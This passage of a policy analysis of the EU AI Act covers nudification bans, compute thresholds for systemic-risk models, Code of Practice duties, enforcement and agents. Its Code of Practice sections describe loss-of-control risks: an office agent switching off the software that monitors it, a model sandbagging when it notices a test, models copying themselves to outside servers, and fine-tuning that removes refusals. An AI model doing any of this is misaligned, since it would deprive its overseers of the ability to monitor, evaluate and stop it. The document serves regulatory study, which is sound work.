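The early results are poor. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, the first day of the ban, according to an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation for Green members of the European Parliament, reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that seemed to have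 gone was governed by Estonian law. A first-day check cannot show how well enforcement will work in the long run, but the companies had known the date since July.

In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. The Brussels Times reported that Belgium had backed the ban in the Council, but that its parliament had not yet set a date to vote on the law that would appoint its regulator.

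The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

### Whether the bans are too narrow

A common criticism of Article 5 is that its conditions and exceptions allow too much. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says the harm requirement could be read as permitting manipulation that is not meant to cause harm, even when it works beyond a person's consciousness. The chatbot for smokers is a possible example. Many people would object to an app that secretly changes their habits, even if the new habits are good for them. Permitting such an app is hard to reconcile with the ban's purpose. *Prohibited practices*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes that purpose as protecting human dignity and preventing AI from reducing people to mere tools.

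The policing bans have different gaps. The ban on crime-prediction tools contains the word "solely", so a tool can fall outside the ban if it also draws on objective facts about a crime. Police may use live identification to find a suspect for any of the sixteen kinds of crime listed in Annex II, which include environmental crime as well as murder and terrorism.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the new bans to cover "gateway" sites, which link visitors to nudification tools, and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Covering open-weight models would be difficult under the current text, because a provider is not responsible for results that require significant technical modification. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them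 women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online, but the names or portraits of 22 were on gateway pages.

Another gap is that the ban on use probably does not cover private users, such as a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, because they do not count as deployers. The Omnibus expressly limits the new bans on use to deployers, although PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* interprets Article 5 as applying beyond the defined roles of provider and deployer.

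Article 5 is meant to ban only some harmful uses of AI. A practice it doesn't ban may still be high-risk, and other laws still apply. EU consumer law forbids many misleading sales tactics without requiring proof of significant harm, and criminal law can punish the teenager. The Act also counts harm that builds up over time, so a company can't defend an addictive game by arguing that no single session did much damage. According to the Omnibus recitals, the sexual-image bans must be closely tailored because they restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business.

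This reply is fairly convincing for commercial manipulation, where consumer and data protection authorities also have powers. It is less convincing for live identification by police, because the exceptions permit something the Act otherwise treats as unacceptable. The protection then depends on how strictly national courts and authorities examine each request.

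## Working out whether a model is presumed to carry systemic risk

Article 5 mostly concerns what people do with AI, while the Act's systemic-risk rules concern the model itself. A provider can often use a short calculation to tell whether those rules apply. It first has to establish whether its model is general-purpose. If it is, and its training compute exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that used less compute.

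### Whether the model is general-purpose

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. The Act gives no test for any of these properties.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a rough indicator because the Commission decided it could not list every task a general-purpose model must be able to do. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission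 raised the figure after deciding that several of its reference models, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

Language is part of the indicator because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. In the Commission's view, no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

The indicator can be wrong in both directions, in which case whether a model is general-purpose depends on the range of tasks it can actually perform. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP generates text and exceeds the compute figure, but it is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe. The same goes for a model that only writes songs. A language model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP would still count as general-purpose if it could perform a wide range of tasks well.

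The systemic-risk rules therefore apply only to general-purpose models. A chess model could use a thousand times as much compute as the largest chatbot and still fall outside them. The full prohibition in the tool-only proposals doesn't cover narrow systems either.

### Estimating the training compute

For many large language models, the guidelines accept a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

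A token is a word or part of a word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. The first two models in the table below are real, unnamed models from the guidelines, and the other two are invented.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
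| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below the general-purpose indicator |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Probably general-purpose |
| 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | Probably general-purpose, no presumption of systemic risk |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk |

A model's size alone is a poor guide to how much compute its training used. The model with 600 million parameters used more than the one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

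The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so putting the full parameter count into the formula would overstate their compute.

A provider can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With the peak chip speed that the guidelines use in one example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half that speed would pass 10^25 FLOP in just over 23 days.

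The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute if the provider believes that the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold of 10^25, may therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10^25.

### What counts towards the total

The 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute, so the main training run is only part of the total. Under the guidelines, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities counts, with some exceptions.

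| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Earlier training of any existing model whose parameters the provider builds on | Training the parent model used in distillation |
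| | Training reward models |
| | Failed experiments that only teach the staff something |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, "parent" model. A reward model scores another model's answers during training.

The hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters starts at 3.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, well below the threshold of 10^25. Suppose its provider then uses another 8 × 10^24 on training that counts towards the threshold, such as a long round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training reinforces what worked. The total reaches 1.16 × 10^25, and the presumption applies. If the provider had used the same amount of compute on safety tests, the total would have stayed at 3.6 × 10^24. Providers below the threshold should therefore keep track of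 their compute for as long as they are developing the model.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model has passed the threshold or will pass it. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

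When notifying the European Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture and expected tool use. It then assesses whether the arguments manifestly call the presumption into question.

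A provider cannot avoid the classification by pointing to safeguards, such as its model's refusal to discuss weapons, because the Commission regards these as ways of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The provider's duties continue while it contests the presumption. If the Commission accepts its arguments, the duties end when the Commission informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

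Some models have a better chance of rebutting the presumption now than in 2025. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, and it considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly forty times the compute used for the invented model with 100 billion parameters. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, so a provider launching the invented model at the end of 2026 could plausibly argue that the model is far behind the leading ones. Its benchmark results would have to support this, because an efficiently trained model can be much better than expected from its training compute.

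The rules are less clear for a model that was among the leaders when its provider notified it but has since fallen behind. Article 52 allows the provider of a model the Commission has individually designated to request a reassessment after six months if there are new reasons. It gives no similar express right to a provider whose model was classified under the compute presumption.

### When another company modifies the model

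Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 100 billion parameters, that would be more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

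If the original model carries systemic risk and the modification exceeds the one-third threshold, the Commission presumes that the new version has high-impact capabilities too. The company that modified it must then send its own notification.

An ordinary model can also become a systemic-risk model when another company modifies it. Suppose a different company had used the extra 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train the model with 30 billion parameters further. That company would become a provider, because the extra compute is far more than a third of the original 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines also count the compute used to train the inherited parameters, so the company would apparently have to notify the Commission of a model with a total of 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP.

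Most fine-tuning stays below the one-third mark, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and this spares many small developers a lot of work. But compute is a particularly weak sign of risk here, because fine-tuning that uses little compute can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. The one-third mark is only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that such a change is significant.

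### Designation below the threshold

Article 51 covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, regardless of its compute. But until the Commission adopts other benchmarks or indicators, a company must notify the Commission only if its model meets the compute threshold or falls under the rule on modified systemic-risk models. For other models, the Commission has to act first. It can designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the leading models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

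Annex XIII lists the criteria for designating a general-purpose AI model as carrying systemic risk. The first are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*). Later criteria include the types of input and output, the results of evaluations, and the model's reach (Springlex, *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*). The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

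Under point (e), which also covers benchmarks and evaluations, the European Commission considers how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can access. This point is the basis for the Commission's statement that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designation.

This is probably autonomy's most important role in the Act, but it is a limited one. Only a general-purpose model can be designated, so a self-driving system cannot qualify through its autonomy. The model must also be equivalent to the most advanced models in capabilities or impact. If the model with 30 billion parameters could run a company's purchasing for a week as well as the leading models can, its autonomy might be the deciding factor. A less capable agent would not qualify just because its owner let it run unsupervised. The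 recital on designation, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so the Commission cannot rely on just one of them.

Access to tools is hard to take into account because the Commission designates models, whereas tools usually belong to the system around the model. Under the definitions that Sun and colleagues propose, a browser that a start-up connects to a model would normally be part of the start-up's system. The same model can have no tools in one product and fifty in another, without its provider knowing about either. One solution would be to assess how well the model uses tools when it has them. The AI Office has begun to seek outside help with this kind of testing through a call for tenders on AI safety that includes work on evaluating agents.

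### ESM3, a biology model below the threshold

ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, is a difficult case for designation because it may be dangerous even though it cannot hold a conversation. A scientist enters partial information about a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 should face the systemic-risk duties but concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present.

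Their case for designation starts with the danger of a biological attack, which they divided into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation. They also find some support in the Act. Its recitals treat models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general, and mention lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs the Commission should consider. ESM3 can do several tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure and designing a new one, and other software can build on its results.

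The argument against designating ESM3 is that it is not a general-purpose model and that Annex XIII therefore does not apply to it. All its tasks concern proteins. The guidelines' indicator requires a model to generate language or to turn text into images or video, and ESM3 does not work in human language. The guidelines also give a model trained only to model physical systems as an example of one outside the category. The annex mentions biological sequences, but this does not prove that a protein model can be general-purpose, because it could refer to a chatbot that also handles DNA.

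Researchers also disagree about the danger. Some of those cited by Qureshi and colleagues think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk much, while others think AI tools are highly likely to help attackers. Qureshi and colleagues call their own ratings subjective and accept that an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory.

One of their figures also looks wrong. They attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download. That version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, so the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The higher figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which is available only through an online service with safety filters. This weakens their case, because the freely available model probably falls below even the 10^23 FLOP indicator.

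The Commission could still try to designate ESM3. The guidelines are not binding, and they allow for exceptional cases in which a model is general-purpose without meeting the indicator. But the Commission would have to interpret generality more broadly than it does in its guidelines, and its decision could be challenged in court. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines, for instance to cover models with broad abilities within one specialised field. They also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a model whether or not it is general-purpose. That would be more secure, but would require new legislation.

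### How well compute tracks capability

The argument for using compute is based on scaling laws, the patterns researchers have found in how models improve with more training. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), models trained with more compute tend to make smaller errors in predicting data, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. More capable models may pose greater risks if people misuse them or if the models pursue the wrong objectives. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present. The Act's recitals set a higher standard, requiring thresholds to be strong predictors of generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

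The presumption no longer fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities well. The Act defines them by comparison with the most advanced models, but the threshold now covers dozens of models, some of them years old. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and could not confidently rule out another 22. Its data go up to about mid-2025, so the number must be higher today. The list includes the original GPT-4 from 2023, which is now far behind the most advanced models. Epoch AI separately projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

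It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a model is above the threshold, because many companies do not publish how much compute they use for training. Epoch AI estimates some of these figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could easily be below the threshold.

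Efficiency gains create the opposite problem. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a new model below the threshold can outperform an older one above it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably used less than 10^25 FLOP, although they were strong at mathematics and programming for their time.

Distillation widens this gap because the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the parent model. Suppose a company trains a dense model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the threshold. It then uses this parent to generate 2 trillion tokens of private training text for a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, and this counts toward the smaller model's total. Training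 the smaller model on 20 trillion tokens, including the new text, takes another 3.6 × 10^24. The total is 7.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold of 10^25, so the smaller model is not presumed to carry systemic risk.

The threshold also excludes the compute used when customers run a model. A reasoning model can do much better on a hard problem in an hour than in a few seconds, with the same training compute. A company can also run hundreds of copies on one project. Epoch AI did not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because the relationship between scores and training compute may be different for those models.

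Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026) that systemic risk also depends on how widely and deeply society relies on a model. This more basic objection would apply even if compute measured capability perfectly. If hundreds of employers and lenders used the same modest model, a single bias in it could affect decisions across the economy, while a compute-intensive model with few users might have much less effect. They compare the Act unfavourably with the Digital Services Act, which puts its systemic-risk duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Annex XIII of the AI Act partly meets their objection by including reach among its criteria, but they consider it still too closely tied to the most advanced models.

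### Whether the threshold has changed

The Omnibus did not change the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026). Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law.

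The Commission was due to brief EU countries in September 2025 on its plans to update the threshold, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

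Changing the compute threshold alone would not solve the problem. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt older models no longer near the frontier, but also more of the small, efficient models that outperform them. Lowering it would catch some of the efficient models along with many ordinary products. The European Commission has mentioned the possibility of additional thresholds. Testing what a model can do would address both problems better than any compute figure, but a provider could not be sure of the results before training. For now, compute seems good enough for deciding which companies to look at first, provided that the Commission is willing to designate efficient models below the threshold and accept well-founded rebuttals from providers of models above it.

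## Meeting the systemic-risk duties, and when they can stop a model

Article 55 of the Act gives the provider of a model classed as carrying systemic risk four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU that could come from developing, selling or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware that holds it from attack and theft.

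Article 55 sets no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its full text on these duties. The independent experts who led the drafting of that chapter expected it to concern only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that does not sign the Code has the same four duties but must show by other means that it meets them.

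Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a large model, which it plans to sell as the basis for office agents. It needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it will judge and manage the risks of its models. The company must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy. During training, the company runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, for example each time the training compute passes a certain figure. It must complete a full assessment before the model goes on sale.

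### Choosing which risks to assess

Every signatory must consider four risks, even if it thinks they are remote for its model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance because the model helps an amateur to make a weapon
- loss of control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

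The Code defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Examples would be an agent that keeps working after its owner tells it to stop, or a model that copies itself to a server its developer cannot reach. The possible causes listed in the Code include deception, self-replication, power-seeking, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, behaviour that differs from what people intended, and a model creating or improving other AI on its own.

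The Code's manipulation risk is the part of the EU rules closest to what worries Aguirre. It concerns manipulation on a much larger scale than Article 5 requires for its ban, which can be broken by defrauding one pensioner.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure, democratic processes or public mental health. These count as systemic only if they are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. In one scenario for the office model, an agent under pressure to finish a project might switch off the software that monitors it.

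### Testing the model

Because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, the Code requires evaluators to draw out the model's full abilities with at least state-of-the-art methods. They must match the skill of the attackers in the relevant scenario and give the model the tools and supporting software it is likely to have in use. If the company expects customers to connect the model to a browser and a payment account, for example, testing it only in a chat window would not be enough. Evaluators must also reduce the chance that the model notices the test and deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

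The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of these evaluations. Independent evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, which can include a version with few or no safeguards. A company can do without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. To qualify on the second ground, it must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Companies therefore do much of this work on models that are more capable than their predecessors.

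The company then estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. It can use numbers or words such as "moderate" and "critical", so two companies could describe the same danger in ways that are hard to compare.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier higher than the model has reached. It must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. The Code does not prescribe the tiers, so the ones below for loss of control are invented.

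| Tier | What the model can do | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete office tasks lasting an hour | Activity logs |
| 2 | Work unsupervised for a week and use unfamiliar software | Constant monitoring and limits on payments |
| 3 | Copy itself to outside servers and avoid detection | No release until much stronger safeguards exist |

Suppose the tests put the office model in tier 2. Before selling it, the company must check that the monitoring works and also allow the safety margin the Code requires. The margin is needed because the tests may have missed some abilities, the model may improve with better software around it, and users may find ways to disable the safeguards. A company whose model falls just short of tier 3 might therefore have to treat it as tier 3.

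The company itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must explain in a Model Report why it considers the risk acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion, and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before officials see all the evidence. The Code does not require the company to wait for the Office's approval.

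There are good reasons to leave this decision to the company. Its staff know the model best, and legislators writing the Act in 2023 could hardly have listed the abilities that would matter most in 2026. But the company has investors and competitors, and it sets the standard that determines whether it can sell its own product. It could loosen its tiers as a new model approached the limit. The Code makes this harder to hide, because the company must record what changed in each update to the Framework and why, and the AI Office receives the updated version. Officials could object that the new tiers were not appropriate, but only if they noticed the problem.

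### What happens if the risk is too high

If a signatory judges a model's systemic risks unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that it soon will, it must act before it continues developing, selling or using the model. It must hold the model back, restrict access, or withdraw or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the risks again. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company has to repeat this process until every identified risk is acceptable.

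If no available safeguard were good enough for the office model, the company could not put it on the market without breaking its commitment. It is less clear whether the company would have to stop working on the model altogether. Some safeguards can only be developed by working on the model, and the company could argue that studying it on a closed network is acceptably safe even though selling it is not.

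The systemic-risk tiers are the closest the EU rules come to a limit on capability. They are defined by what a model can do, and reaching one can block a release even if every planned use is lawful. However, the same capability can be acceptable with better safeguards. Each company also sets its own limit, so one could release a model that a more cautious competitor would withhold.

The rule about when to proceed is also in the voluntary Code, not in Article 55. A company that has not signed must still reduce systemic risks, but it has not promised to stop if it fails to do so. If such a company sold a model after its own tests had found serious, unmanaged risks, the AI Office would still have a strong case against it under Article 55.

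A rule like Aguirre's would require the developer of an autonomous, general and highly capable system to guarantee its security before building it, whereas the Code requires only a reasoned judgement that the risk is acceptable.

### Where autonomy comes into the assessment

The chapter applies to models, not to the systems built around them. But signatories recognise that they should consider foreseeable features of those systems, including the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, which the compute threshold leaves out.

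The Code lists autonomy among the capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk, along with long-term planning, using tools such as a computer, evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. A separate list covers the circumstances in which a model operates, such as its access to tools or critical infrastructure, the level of human oversight, and its interactions with other AI systems.

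The two lists separate what a model can do on its own from what people allow it to do, and a company following the Code has to consider both. The office model may be able to run a purchasing department for a week, but one customer might let it do so while another might insist on approving every order.

After release, the company must also update its Model Report if the model's abilities or its integration into other products change materially, for example because the model gains new tools or more computing power. If the company makes such a change deliberately and plans to sell the result, it must finish the new assessment first. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code's examples of safeguards include some designed for agents, such as ways to identify them and tools for monitoring incidents.

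The systemic-risk duties don't set a maximum level of autonomy. A company must consider autonomy when it looks for risks, but two companies could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

### Security and incident reports

The cybersecurity duty covers theft by people and escape by the model. At a minimum, signatories must protect against insiders and against outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code counts AI models among insider threats, so signatories must also reduce the risk of a model copying itself to outside systems, for instance by running it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. A provider is exempt from these security commitments if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download, since stealing it would give an attacker little.

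When something goes wrong, the deadline for the company's first report depends on the harm. It is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
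| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even without proof. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing. The company would have five days to report a break-in like the ones in the summer of 2026 if it were a serious breach, although there is a dispute over whether the Act, including this duty, covers models in testing.

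### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office does not have to accept a company's judgement. The European Commission expects its technical talks with companies to intensify, if anything, now that it has enforcement powers.

If the talks are not enough, the Office can formally request documents and information. A company that ignores a request may receive another and can then be fined for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the company can be fined even if nothing wrong has been found with the model. The Office can also demand access to the model and evaluate it, itself or through independent experts.

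Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties. It can also order measures to reduce a systemic risk in the EU if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, and Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

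A recall would remove a model from the EU market, but the company could keep selling it elsewhere. A recall would also do little about copies that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. The 3 per cent limit is less than half the maximum percentage for breaking the bans in Article 5, even though failing to control one of the most advanced models could do far more damage than most banned practices.

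### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Many of the questions were about copyright. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

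Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. Virkkunen, who did not name the companies, said the Commission wanted to know how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. The Commission did not send this request to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

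The Office has few people to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, as Stan reported in July. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. The figures may not cover the same teams, but the gap is large. The experts also wanted the Commission to hire the way Britain's AI Security Institute did, by approaching leading researchers directly, recruiting quickly and paying much more than government normally does.

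The Office has made some progress, opening channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointing a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate. Abate's research concerns the safety, verification and control of AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

After the October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

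On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the Commission adopts that view in a decision and the companies challenge it, the EU's courts could resolve much of the uncertainty about models in testing.

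Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter that asks EU leaders to use all available powers if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter comes from three organisations and is supported by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including Stuart Russell. It also argues that the EU needs to be able to verify what companies report about their compute and test results. This second request seems more urgent, because the power to recall a model is of limited use if the Office depends on the provider to discover that the model is dangerous.

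### Whether the rules suit AI agents

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act can deal with agents, even if the Commission enforces it well. They think its approach arguably suits conventional AI and even generative AI. They criticise the Act for assuming that AI systems are bounded products with stable risks, and for relying on a clear division of responsibility between the companies involved.

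In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suitable products but sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who pushed for them, and lost money. It also offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version with better oversight, including another AI agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. When the Wall Street Journal tried the same system, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

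The losses were trivial, and a badly run shop is not a systemic risk. But the example shows why a good test result in one setting may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves in another, where people treat it differently.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. If an insurer's AI agent sends medical records to the wrong people, the laboratory knows how it trained the model, the start-up that built the agent knows which tools it added, and the insurer knows what instructions its staff gave. It may be that none of them knew enough to prevent the mistake. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make these information gaps worse. They also find the Act's human oversight requirements poorly suited to systems that companies buy so that people do not have to supervise them.

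The European Commission considers the existing definitions enough to cover agents. It reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface, so the rules for both models and systems can apply. The Commission also points to the parts of the Code on autonomy and tool use.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act, and they credit the Code with requiring extensive measures against misuse. They disagree with the Commission about whether the rules work well once they apply.

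The Code partly addresses their criticism. A signatory has to test its model with the tools it expects customers to use and reassess the risks when those tools change, so the risk assessment is not fixed at release. This works best when a laboratory sells its own agent and can see how people use it.

It works less well when another company builds the agent. A start-up that connects the office model to a payment system and a customer database normally has no duties under Article 55, because it did not develop or significantly modify the model. The laboratory may never learn about the connection. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, and they would not require the start-up to assess the agent again if its use is not high-risk.

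## Applying a tool-only rule based on autonomy, generality and intelligence

The AI Act has no rule that bans the sale of an agent simply for being too capable and too independent. The fullest proposal for such a rule is *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay whose appendices set out liability rules, licensing tiers and limits on computing power.

Aguirre's scheme targets artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most mental work. He reads the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence, the three properties he does not want combined. A regulator applying his scheme to a product would first check for those properties, then see whether the maker can claim an exemption, and only then turn to the duties. The compute limits apply separately.

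### Checking for the three properties

One of the appendices explains when a system counts as strong in each property.

| Property | When a system is strong in it | Examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
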